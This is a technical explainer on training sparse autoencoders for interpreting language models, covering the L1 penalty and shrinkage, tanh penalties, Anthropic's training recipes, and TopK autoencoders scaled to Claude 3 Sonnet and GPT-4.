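# Training large sparse autoencoders: TopK, JumpReLU and auxiliary losses

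## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its trainer must decide

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites the internal activations of another network as a sum of a few vectors drawn from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, train these autoencoders on language models in the hope that each vector will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The list is called the dictionary, its entries are called latents, and the number of entries is the autoencoder's width. The language model under study is called the subject model. A feature is a property that researchers think the subject model represents, and a latent may or may not capture one. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

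### Why researchers look for more directions than dimensions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Many sparse autoencoders are trained on activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this stream as the sum of a token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another, so rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning.

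The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A single MLP layer (the block of neurons that follows attention) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the neurons that have written to the stream by halfway through a fifty-layer model outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

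Most neurons in an MLP layer are hard to interpret, although they look like good units of analysis because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes such polysemanticity as a roadblock to understanding networks. One possible cause it gives is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

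In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features, two dimensions and every feature present on every input, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning most were absent from any given input, such networks stored extra features at angles that were no longer right angles. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but sparse features are rarely active at the same time. A purely linear version of the network never stored extra features. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

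If language models do store features this way, then recovering them means reconstructing a long vector from a much shorter one. This problem generally has no unique answer, but it becomes solvable when the long vector is mostly zeros. Compressed sensing is the study of this case, though solving the problem exactly is NP-hard. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before choosing an autoencoder, both because it scales to very large datasets and because a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the subject model itself cannot access. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

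### The equations and the measures

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ dimensions, and let the autoencoder have $n$ latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder computes the latents' values $z$, and the decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_i$$

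The quantity inside the ReLU is the pre-activation. The ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a latent fires when its pre-activation is positive. Each latent has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ used for detection, and a decoder vector $w_i$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ used for reconstruction. These two vectors need not point in the same direction. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them. One reason is that when latents have similar decoder vectors, encoder vectors that point further apart help keep one latent from firing in place of another.

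The baseline loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' activation sizes, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. The trainer would like to penalise the number of active latents instead, but that count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute because it reduces the size of every activation as well as the number of active latents. This leads to shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of how strongly latents fire.

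The penalty can also fall without any gain in sparsity. Halving every latent's activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or which latents fire. Unless something fixed the decoder's scale, training would keep shrinking the activations and growing the decoder vectors without limit.

Three measures are commonly used to evaluate a trained autoencoder. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Normalised error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant guess. Delta loss is the increase in the subject model's prediction loss when its activations are replaced by the reconstructions. Squared error weights all directions in activation space equally, but some affect the model's predictions far more than others, and delta loss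 reflects that difference.

Many papers report delta loss in a rescaled form, loss recovered. Writing $\mathrm{CE}$ for the subject model's prediction loss, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\text{reconstruction}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}{\mathrm{CE}(\text{zeros}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}$$

where the comparison case replaces the activations with zeros. High scores on this scale can mislead, because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model and almost anything looks good beside it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give a striking case from OpenAI's GPT-4. Their largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

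### The sparsity-fidelity frontier

Making an autoencoder sparser makes its reconstructions less accurate. The clearest published measurements of this tradeoff are in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of research notes from April of that year. The notes report groups of autoencoders with 131,072 latents, all trained on small transformers for 200,000 steps, with only $\lambda$ varying within each group.

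| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
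| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

On the residual stream, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of active latents from about 82 to about 9 and multiplies the error by more than 2.5. The two autoencoders are points on the same curve, the sparsity-fidelity frontier, and a trainer picks a point according to whether short descriptions or accurate ones matter more. To compare two training methods, researchers therefore train several autoencoders of different sparsity with each method and plot error or recovered loss against L0. One method beats another if it gives a more faithful reconstruction at every level of sparsity.

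The training loss combines both terms, but it does not work as the single score because $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Anthropic warns in its notes that losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable. The coefficients themselves are also hard to compare across papers. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the elements of the vector but sum the L1 penalty, so for activations with 512 dimensions their coefficient of 0.004 corresponds to about 2 in the equation above, before accounting for any difference in the scale of the inputs.

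Comparing at equal L0 is more robust, but it can still mislead. Anthropic describes a case in which training half as many latents for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Gao and colleagues observe that a wider autoencoder reaches a low error more easily at the same L0, because choosing 32 latents out of a million conveys more information than choosing 32 out of a thousand.

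The frontier is also uninformative at its extremes. An infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could place a decoder vector on every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. With close to $d$ active latents, reconstruction also becomes trivial, because the active decoder vectors can span nearly the whole activation space.

None of these measures shows whether a person can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues tried to capture this in a single number, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and its data. But the score did not generally track their own judgement of interpretability, and runs with hundreds of active latents could score better than sparser ones. They instead relied on reading examples by hand, along with reconstruction error, toy problems with known answers, and histograms of how often each latent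 fires.

### The 2023 baseline

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, deliberately chose a model that was easy to study, a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and a 512-neuron MLP, trained on 100 billion tokens. They ran it on 40 million passages of text and kept the MLP activations of 250 tokens from each. That gave 10 billion vectors, which they shuffled so that each batch mixed many sources. They trained the autoencoders on about 8 billion of these vectors, without repeating any, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors each. The autoencoders ranged in width from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072.

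The autoencoder was the one defined above, with a ReLU, an L1 penalty and decoder vectors held at length one. Four times in the first 100,000 steps, they also resampled dead latents, which had stopped firing, by giving them new weights aimed at poorly reconstructed inputs. They acknowledged that they supported these choices with intuition and anecdote rather than controlled comparisons.

The researchers studied one autoencoder of 4,096 latents most closely. It recovered 79% of the loss that the MLP layer accounts for, while the widest autoencoder, trained with a low penalty, recovered 94.5%. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Excluding these, one researcher scored latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0. The latents were scored over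 separate ranges of activation strength, and their median score was 12. This gap is large, but it rests on a single rater and 162 latents and neurons in all.

Width, the number of latents, has no obvious right value. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. Their autoencoder with 4,096 had three, one responding more to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. The one with 16,384 had many more. They call this feature splitting, and it gave them some reason to think the exact number of latents matters less than one might expect.

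### Five decisions and a growing width

To train even this small autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues had to settle five questions, and later recipes answer them differently.

1. What makes the code sparse? The baseline penalises activation size. The main alternatives fix the number of active latents outright or learn a threshold that each latent must pass.
2. What fixes the decoder's scale? The baseline holds every decoder vector at length one. By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped that constraint and counted the lengths in the penalty, and believed this to be its most important change since the 2023 paper.
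3. How are the inputs scaled? If every activation vector doubles in length, the squared error quadruples while the L1 penalty only doubles. The same $\lambda$ then has half the force, so a coefficient means little until the trainer has fixed the scale.
4. What should happen to dead latents? Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures.
5. How many latents should fire on a token? The loss cannot answer this, because the trainer chooses $\lambda$. Anthropic reports picking the coefficients that yield the most useful latents for later analysis, which is a judgement and not a measurement.

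All five get harder as autoencoders grow. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron of a 10,000-neuron layer would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than its subject model. Widths still rose quickly. Less than eight months after the one-layer study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The report's later edition (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest width as 34 million latents, about 260 times the 2023 maximum. Gao and colleagues, whose own largest autoencoder had 16 million latents, report that only 12 million of the 34 million were alive.

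| Date | Work | Subject model | Largest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 131,072 |
| April 2024 | Anthropic | Transformers of several sizes | Single-digit millions |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million |

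## The case for keeping a penalty on activation size and repairing it

Templeton and colleagues trained their 34-million-latent autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet with the same kind of loss as the one-layer study of 2023, squared error plus an L1 penalty. Anthropic's researchers already knew that the penalty causes shrinkage, an underestimate of latent activations, but they kept it and looked for ways to correct the shrinkage during 2024.

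The penalty is practical partly because it needs only ordinary gradients. When the decoder vectors have length one, its gradient is $\lambda$ for every active latent, however large the activation. A latent that fires without helping to reduce the squared error therefore shrinks a little at each training step until it stops firing.

The penalty also lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, since one token might need 400 and another 20. Gao and colleagues argue for fixing this number, but they concede that forcing every token to use exactly $k$ latents is "likely suboptimal" and that constraining the average would be ideal.

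A third advantage is that once $\lambda$ is fixed, the trainer has a single number to minimise, the total loss, and can use it to compare runs. Templeton and colleagues found that autoencoders with a low loss at $\lambda = 5$ tended to have interpretable latents and to do better on other measures, such as L0 and the number of dead latents. They called the loss an imperfect proxy and had little confidence that it was the best one, but it let them tune a very large autoencoder with the usual methods for neural networks.

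### The Claude 3 Sonnet recipe

Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature spread over several of them should appear there in one piece. They also expected the middle of the model to hold its more abstract features. They trained three autoencoders, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, all with $\lambda = 5$.

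For the details they refer to the training notes that Anthropic had published in April 2024. The loss there is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert w_i\rVert_2$$

which counts the length of each decoder vector in the penalty instead of holding it at one. The encoder reads the scaled activation vector directly, without first subtracting the decoder's bias. The other defaults in the notes are these:

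| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Starting decoder vectors | Random directions, all of one short length (about 0.1) |
| Starting encoder | Transpose of the decoder |
| Starting biases | Zero |
| Optimiser | Adam, no weight decay |
| Batch | 2,048 or 4,096 activation vectors |
| Steps | 200,000, adjusted by scaling laws |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling linearly to zero over the last 20% of training |
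| Gradient norm | Clipped to 1 |
| $\lambda$ | Rises linearly from zero over the first 5% of training, then stays at 5 |
| Fine-tuning afterwards | None |

The slow start for $\lambda$ plausibly helps keep the L1 penalty from killing latents before they learn a useful direction. Anthropic's researchers had described this problem two months earlier and called it a constant struggle.

Compute grows with the product of width and training steps, so on a fixed budget a wider autoencoder gets fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders to find the best balance. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to set the length of the 34-million-feature run and to choose a narrow range of learning rates for it. Each run passed through its data only once.

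All three autoencoders averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, compared with 33 on the four-layer model's residual stream at the same $\lambda$. They explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their normalised error was at most 0.35. A size penalty could therefore work on a commercial model. But because all three autoencoders were trained with the same recipe, we can't tell from them how much of the unexplained variance the penalty caused.

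### How the penalty shrinks activations

A single latent is enough to show the distortion. Let its decoder vector $w$ have length one, let the decoder bias be zero, and let the activation vector be $x = a\,w$ with $a > 0$. The correct activation is then $a$. If the encoder outputs $z$, the reconstruction is $z\,w$, the squared error is $(a - z)^2$, and the loss is

$$\ell(z) = (a - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0$$

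Its derivative is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which equals zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, that value is negative, and the best permitted choice is zero. So

$$z^* = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty shrinks every activation by 0.2, stopping at zero. A true activation of 1.0 becomes 0.8, a loss of one fifth. One of 0.3 becomes 0.1, a loss of two thirds, and one of 0.15 becomes 0.

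The subtraction is constant because the penalty's gradient stays at $\lambda$ while the squared error's gradient shrinks as $z$ approaches $a$. The two gradients balance when $z$ is $\lambda/2$ below $a$. More training does not close this gap, because the loss is lowest there.

In practice, a latent is usually active alongside others, and their decoder vectors overlap. If two active latents have decoder vectors with cosine similarity $c$, the same calculation shows that the penalty lowers each activation by $\lambda/(2(1+c))$, provided both stay active. At $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, each loses 0.13 instead of 0.2, because each latent's contribution partly offsets the other's shortfall. The size of the underestimate therefore depends on which other latents are active, which makes it harder to correct with a formula.

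A ReLU encoder can produce the shrunken value exactly, with an encoder vector equal to $w$ and a bias of $-\lambda/2$. This bias sets both the threshold below which the latent is zero and the amount by which its activation is too small above that threshold. The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separates these two functions.

A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the underestimate but also lowers the threshold for firing, because both depend on $\lambda/2$. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.2 turns the three activations into 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, which halves the underestimate but makes the third latent fire. Some of the latents that newly fire will carry real information, and others will respond to interference from their neighbours.

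The runs Anthropic published in April 2024 on the four-layer model's residual stream are consistent with this. Lowering $\lambda$ from 10 to 2 raised the number of active latents more than ninefold, but the sum of their activations grew only 2.4 times. This implies that the average activation of an active latent fell from about 1.4 to about 0.4, in Anthropic's units. The penalty should shrink each latent's activation less at the lower setting, so the fall must come from many newly active latents with small activations.

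One can partly avoid this problem by training a ReLU autoencoder with a low penalty and then discarding its weakest activations when using it. Gao and colleagues found that this is sometimes more efficient than training with a penalty high enough to give the same sparsity. The low penalty keeps the activation sizes fairly accurate, and the cut-off restores the sparsity. But the cut-off, rather than the penalty, then determines which latents stay active.

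### Correcting the sizes after training

Another option is to leave training alone and fix the sizes at the end. Wright and Sharkey proposed doing this with a scaling factor $s_i$ for each latent, as Gao and colleagues describe. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i s_i\, z_i\, w_i$$

and the trainer fine-tunes the factors on squared error alone, with no sparsity penalty. The encoder stays frozen, so every latent continues to fire on exactly the same tokens. The freeze matters: with the penalty gone, an encoder that could still learn would let many more latents fire.

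But rescaling cannot exactly undo a subtraction. Suppose the latent from the example above, with $\lambda = 0.4$, has a true activation of 1.0 half the time it fires and 0.3 the other half. The autoencoder outputs 0.8 and 0.1. The single factor that minimises the squared error is about 1.28, which gives 1.02 and 0.13. The strong activation is then almost right, but the weak one is less than half its true value. A true activation of 0.15 is reduced to zero, so no factor can restore it.

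The gains were modest. In five of the six layers of Pythia-70m, an open model with 70 million parameters, the original reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the activation vectors. Fine-tuning the scales alone cut the squared error by about 6% and closed about 16% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Fine-tuning the decoder vectors as well raised those figures to about 9% and 24%. Most of the error remained, although the lengths were much closer to correct.

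Anthropic welcomed the idea as a promising direction in February 2024. Its default recipe in April still had no fine-tuning step, but Anthropic wrote in its notes that month that such a step might plausibly help, and it listed shrinkage among the things to improve.

### A penalty that levels off

Anthropic's own repair changed the penalty. Its researchers had come to believe that shrinkage was at least partly why their autoencoders recovered less of the MLP layer's loss than they had hoped. In February 2024 they reported replacing the L1 term for each latent with

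$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bz)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants that the trainer chooses. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. The slope of the penalty is $A\,(1 - \tanh^2(Bz))$. At $z = 0$ this equals $A$, so a latent on the verge of firing faces the same gradient as under an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$. At $Bz = 2$ the slope has dropped to 7% of $A$, and at $Bz = 4$ to about 0.1%. A strongly active latent could grow further at almost no extra cost, so nothing holds it below its correct value.

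Applying this penalty to the one-latent example with $A = 0.4$ and $B = 4$ shows the difference:

| True activation | L1, λ = 0.4 | L1, λ = 0.2 | Tanh, A = 0.4, B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The tanh penalty sets the weakest activation to zero, as the stronger L1 penalty does, and reproduces the largest one almost perfectly. It only partly corrects the shrinkage of the middle one, where the penalty's slope is not yet close to zero.

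On real activations, Anthropic's tanh autoencoders recovered more loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret, which the researchers traced to the ones that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. They could not get rid of these latents by varying both constants over a wide range or by making several small changes to the architecture.

Anthropic considered whether L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations, which would count in its favour. L1 heavily penalises a latent that fires strongly on many tokens, while tanh penalises it hardly more than one that fires moderately. On the simplest version of this explanation, a strong enough tanh penalty should also remove the frequent latents, but it did not. Anthropic set the tanh penalty aside without a firm explanation of what had gone wrong.

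In June 2024 Anthropic tested Gated autoencoders and TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and set the rest to zero. Both had more latents that fire often than its L1 baseline did. The frequent latents it inspected in a wide, very sparse TopK run did not seem to be a defect, and it concluded that the tanh penalty may have been less pathological than it had thought, at least for autoencoders of that kind.

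Then, in January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe that used tanh again. The sparsity term was

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, z_i \lVert w_i\rVert_2\big), \qquad c = 4$$

and $\lambda$ rose linearly from zero over the whole of training instead of the first 5%. The new recipe also gave each latent a learned threshold, so it was not a simple return to the method of the year before. Anthropic offered it as a starting point for outside groups and said that it had not extensively tested the choices one by one.

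With $c = 4$, this term largely removes the penalty's dependence on activation size. A latent with a unit decoder vector incurs 96% of the maximum penalty at an activation of 0.5 and 99.9% at an activation of 1, so even a tenfold increase beyond that adds almost nothing. Summed over the latents, the term is close to $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, which the L1 penalty was a proxy for.

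### Re-optimising the active latents

All of these repairs are based on the assumption that shrinkage is why L1 autoencoders are less accurate than the alternatives at the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues tested how far this is true by comparing ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty against TopK autoencoders, which are trained on squared error with no size penalty and so should have no shrinkage.

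For each activation vector, they ran the trained encoder and recorded the set $S$ of latents that fired. They then froze that set, kept the decoder as it was, and searched for the activations that would have reconstructed the vector best:

$$\min_{z_i \ge 0,\; i \in S} \; \Big\lVert x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, w_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

If a penalty had been holding the activations down, this search should raise them. It raised them on average in the ReLU autoencoders, but in the TopK autoencoders the changes were smaller and had no upward bias. This is direct evidence that the L1 penalty causes shrinkage in real autoencoders and that TopK avoids it.

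The search also lowered the squared error and the subject model's prediction loss for both kinds of autoencoder. TopK had no shrinkage to undo, so its improvement must come from correcting ordinary estimation errors. An encoder estimates activations in one pass, and a search tailored to each vector can do better. Some of the improvement in the ReLU autoencoders presumably has the same source, so their total improvement overstates the harm from shrinkage.

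The correction closed only part of the gap between the ReLU autoencoders and TopK. The search finds the best possible value for every active latent on every token, so no set of fixed scaling factors could do better with the same decoder and the same active latents. The remaining gap must therefore come from which latents fire or where their decoder vectors point. In the one-latent example, the search would restore 0.8 to 1.0 and 0.1 to 0.3, but it could not restore the activation of 0.15, because the latent was not active on that token.

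Shrinkage is only part of the explanation, and the L1 penalty may still be responsible for the rest. The decoder vectors that Gao and colleagues froze were learned under that penalty, as was the encoder's choice of latents, and training without it from the start could have changed both. Correcting activation sizes after training can't undo these effects, but the tanh penalty can influence them because it acts throughout training.

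Gao and colleagues were testing their own proposal against an older one, which is a reason for some caution about the gap. But Anthropic also found a significant advantage for both TopK and Gated autoencoders in its June 2024 comparison, even though it had put less effort into tuning them than into tuning its L1 baseline. It also pointed out that correcting shrinkage could greatly reduce the error without changing the learned directions. In the frozen-set experiment, for example, the corrected autoencoder has the same decoder vectors as before and its latents fire on the same tokens, so a researcher who labels latents by where they fire would write the same labels for both versions.

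## The case for fixing the number of active latents: TopK and BatchTopK

Without a penalty on activation size, a sparse autoencoder needs another source of sparsity. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed building sparsity into the activation function with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token. The trainer chooses $k$, which fixes L0 at that value for every token.

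The rule was already ten years old. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, had used it on small images of handwritten digits and toys. They wanted to replace the slow searches of classical sparse coding with one matrix multiplication and a sort, and they proved that this shortcut picks the right latents if the decoder vectors overlap little enough. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two decoder vectors, and let $z_1$ and $z_k$ be the largest and smallest of the $k$ true activations. The condition is

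$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

Autoencoders for language models cannot meet this condition at ordinary settings. With $k = 32$ and 32 equally strong activations, it requires every pair of decoder vectors to have a cosine similarity of at most 1/64, or about 0.016. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and any 32,768 directions in that space include a pair with a similarity of at least 0.035. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so TopK may still select the right latents, but the case for using it on language models has to rest on experiments.

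### How TopK computes and learns

TopK takes the place of the ReLU in the encoder, the decoder stays the same, and the main loss is squared error alone:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

The selected latents keep their full values. Gao and colleagues dropped the 2023 baseline's encoder bias because they found that it made no difference to the final error. Their code also applies a ReLU after the selection, but this rarely changes anything because the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

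One can also view TopK as a threshold that varies by token, set to let $k$ latents through. If a token's pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and $k$ is 2, the threshold is between 0.9 and 1.2.

Let $S$ be the set of selected latents, $e = x - \hat{x}$ the error, $v_i$ the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $w_i$ its decoder vector. For a latent in $S$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2\,(e \cdot w_i)\,(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})$$

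Both gradients are zero for every other latent. Gradient descent therefore turns each selected decoder vector towards the part of $x$ still missing from the reconstruction, and it raises a selected latent's activation if the missing part points along $w_i$. No penalty pushes activations down, so there is no shrinkage. The decoder bias receives a gradient from every token.

The selection contributes no gradient. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the selected set $S$ unchanged, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether another latent would have worked better. A latent just below the cutoff gets no more training signal from that token than one far below it. The advantage is that the gradients are exact except at ties, and training needs no substitute for the gradient of a threshold.

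Each latent learns only from the tokens for which it is selected, which becomes a problem as the autoencoder gets wider. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments. At $k = 32$, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents selects each one 32 times per batch on average. With 16 million latents, the average falls to about once every four batches, and a latent that is never selected cannot learn. Gao and colleagues therefore add AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Makhzani and Frey had met the same problem on handwritten digits, and addressed it by starting with $k = 100$ and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

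### Choosing L0 instead of searching for it

With a sparsity penalty, a trainer who wants 32 active latents has to guess a coefficient, train, count the active latents and guess again. The coefficients also transfer poorly between models. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) compared their method with JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a sparsity penalty and a learned threshold for each latent. To get roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents, they used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The Gemma coefficient was 5 times the GPT-2 coefficient for 16 active latents but 1.25 times for 64, so no single conversion factor would have worked.

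TopK removes this search. It also lets researchers vary width while holding sparsity fixed, which Gao and colleagues relied on when they fitted scaling laws. With a penalty, changing the width usually changes L0 too, so either could explain a change in error.

### The comparison with ReLU, ProLU and Gated autoencoders

Gao and colleagues compared how well TopK and three alternatives reconstruct GPT-2 Small's activations, using 32,768 latents. The alternatives were a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, a ProLU autoencoder and a Gated autoencoder. ProLU sets every value below a learned positive threshold to zero and passes the rest unchanged, much as JumpReLU does. The Gated autoencoder computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

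They gave the alternatives a fair amount of tuning. For ReLU, they tried four learning rates and five penalty coefficients, and trained for eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens. They tried three learning rates and five coefficients for Gated, and three learning rates and six coefficients for ProLU, and trained both for six passes.

TopK reached a lower error at a given L0 than ReLU and ProLU, and did about as well as Gated. Anthropic also found TopK and Gated similar in its own check that month. Gated autoencoders let the number of active latents vary, so most of the improvement over ReLU evidently does not depend on fixing that number. If squared error is the measure, the argument for TopK over Gated is mainly that it is simpler and easier to control.

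TopK's advantage was clearer on delta loss. Of the activation functions tested at 131,072 latents, TopK had the best tradeoff between L0 and the subject model's prediction loss. Even when autoencoders had the same squared error and an L0 of 128, the TopK reconstructions damaged predictions less. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPT-4 but were less confident in those runs.

TopK's advantage over ReLU also grew with width. At an L0 of 128, TopK's error fell more steeply as the number of latents rose, so a comparison on narrow autoencoders would have understated its advantage on wide ones. Gao and colleagues had to estimate the ReLU values by interpolating between runs, because no sparsity coefficient gives an L0 of exactly 128. Dead latents do not explain the difference, since the alternatives generally had as few as TopK or fewer.

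### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used the recipe to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They ran GPT-4 on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to bring out its most interesting behaviour.

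Only 7% of the latents were dead at the end of training, which left about 15 million live. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoder was twice as wide but had 12 million live latents under the same definition of dead. The two autoencoders were trained on different models, so these counts compare how much of each dictionary was in use, not its quality.

The reconstructions were much less impressive. When GPT-4 ran on them, it performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. This may be partly because the researchers ran out of compute before the autoencoder converged. GPT-4's size probably also contributed, since larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error at a fixed $k$.

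In *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI's researchers wrote that many latents fired with no clear pattern, and that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. The GPT-4 run showed that TopK trains at this scale with nearly all of its latents alive. OpenAI published no ReLU autoencoder of the same width on GPT-4, so there is no direct comparison with a sparsity penalty at that scale.

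### Autoencoders that fit only one k

A TopK autoencoder can overfit to the value of $k$ used in training. Ideally, a user could rank a token's latents by activation, take as many as needed, and get a better reconstruction with each one added. Gao and colleagues call this a progressive code. They tested for it by training an autoencoder with one value of $k$ and then running it with another, $k'$.

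The squared error fell until $k'$ was slightly above $k$, then rose substantially as $k'$ grew further. Makhzani and Frey had likewise found that using slightly more than $k$ units after training improved classification somewhat. The effect on the subject model's predictions was milder than on squared error, but the extra latents still made the reconstruction worse.

The training rule may explain this. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues noted that the pre-activation ranked $k+1$ is usually still well above zero. That value never reaches the decoder during training, so its size is never corrected. If a user later passes it to the decoder, it adds a vector that may duplicate what the first $k$ already reconstruct.

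Their remedy, Multi-TopK, trains on two values at once. Writing $\mathcal{L}(k)$ for the squared error with $k$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, the training loss also includes the error when reconstructing from 128 latents, at one eighth of the weight. This was enough to give a progressive code over all the values of $k'$ they tried, but it made reconstruction slightly worse at the original $k$. For the time being, they recommended training a separate autoencoder for each sparsity.

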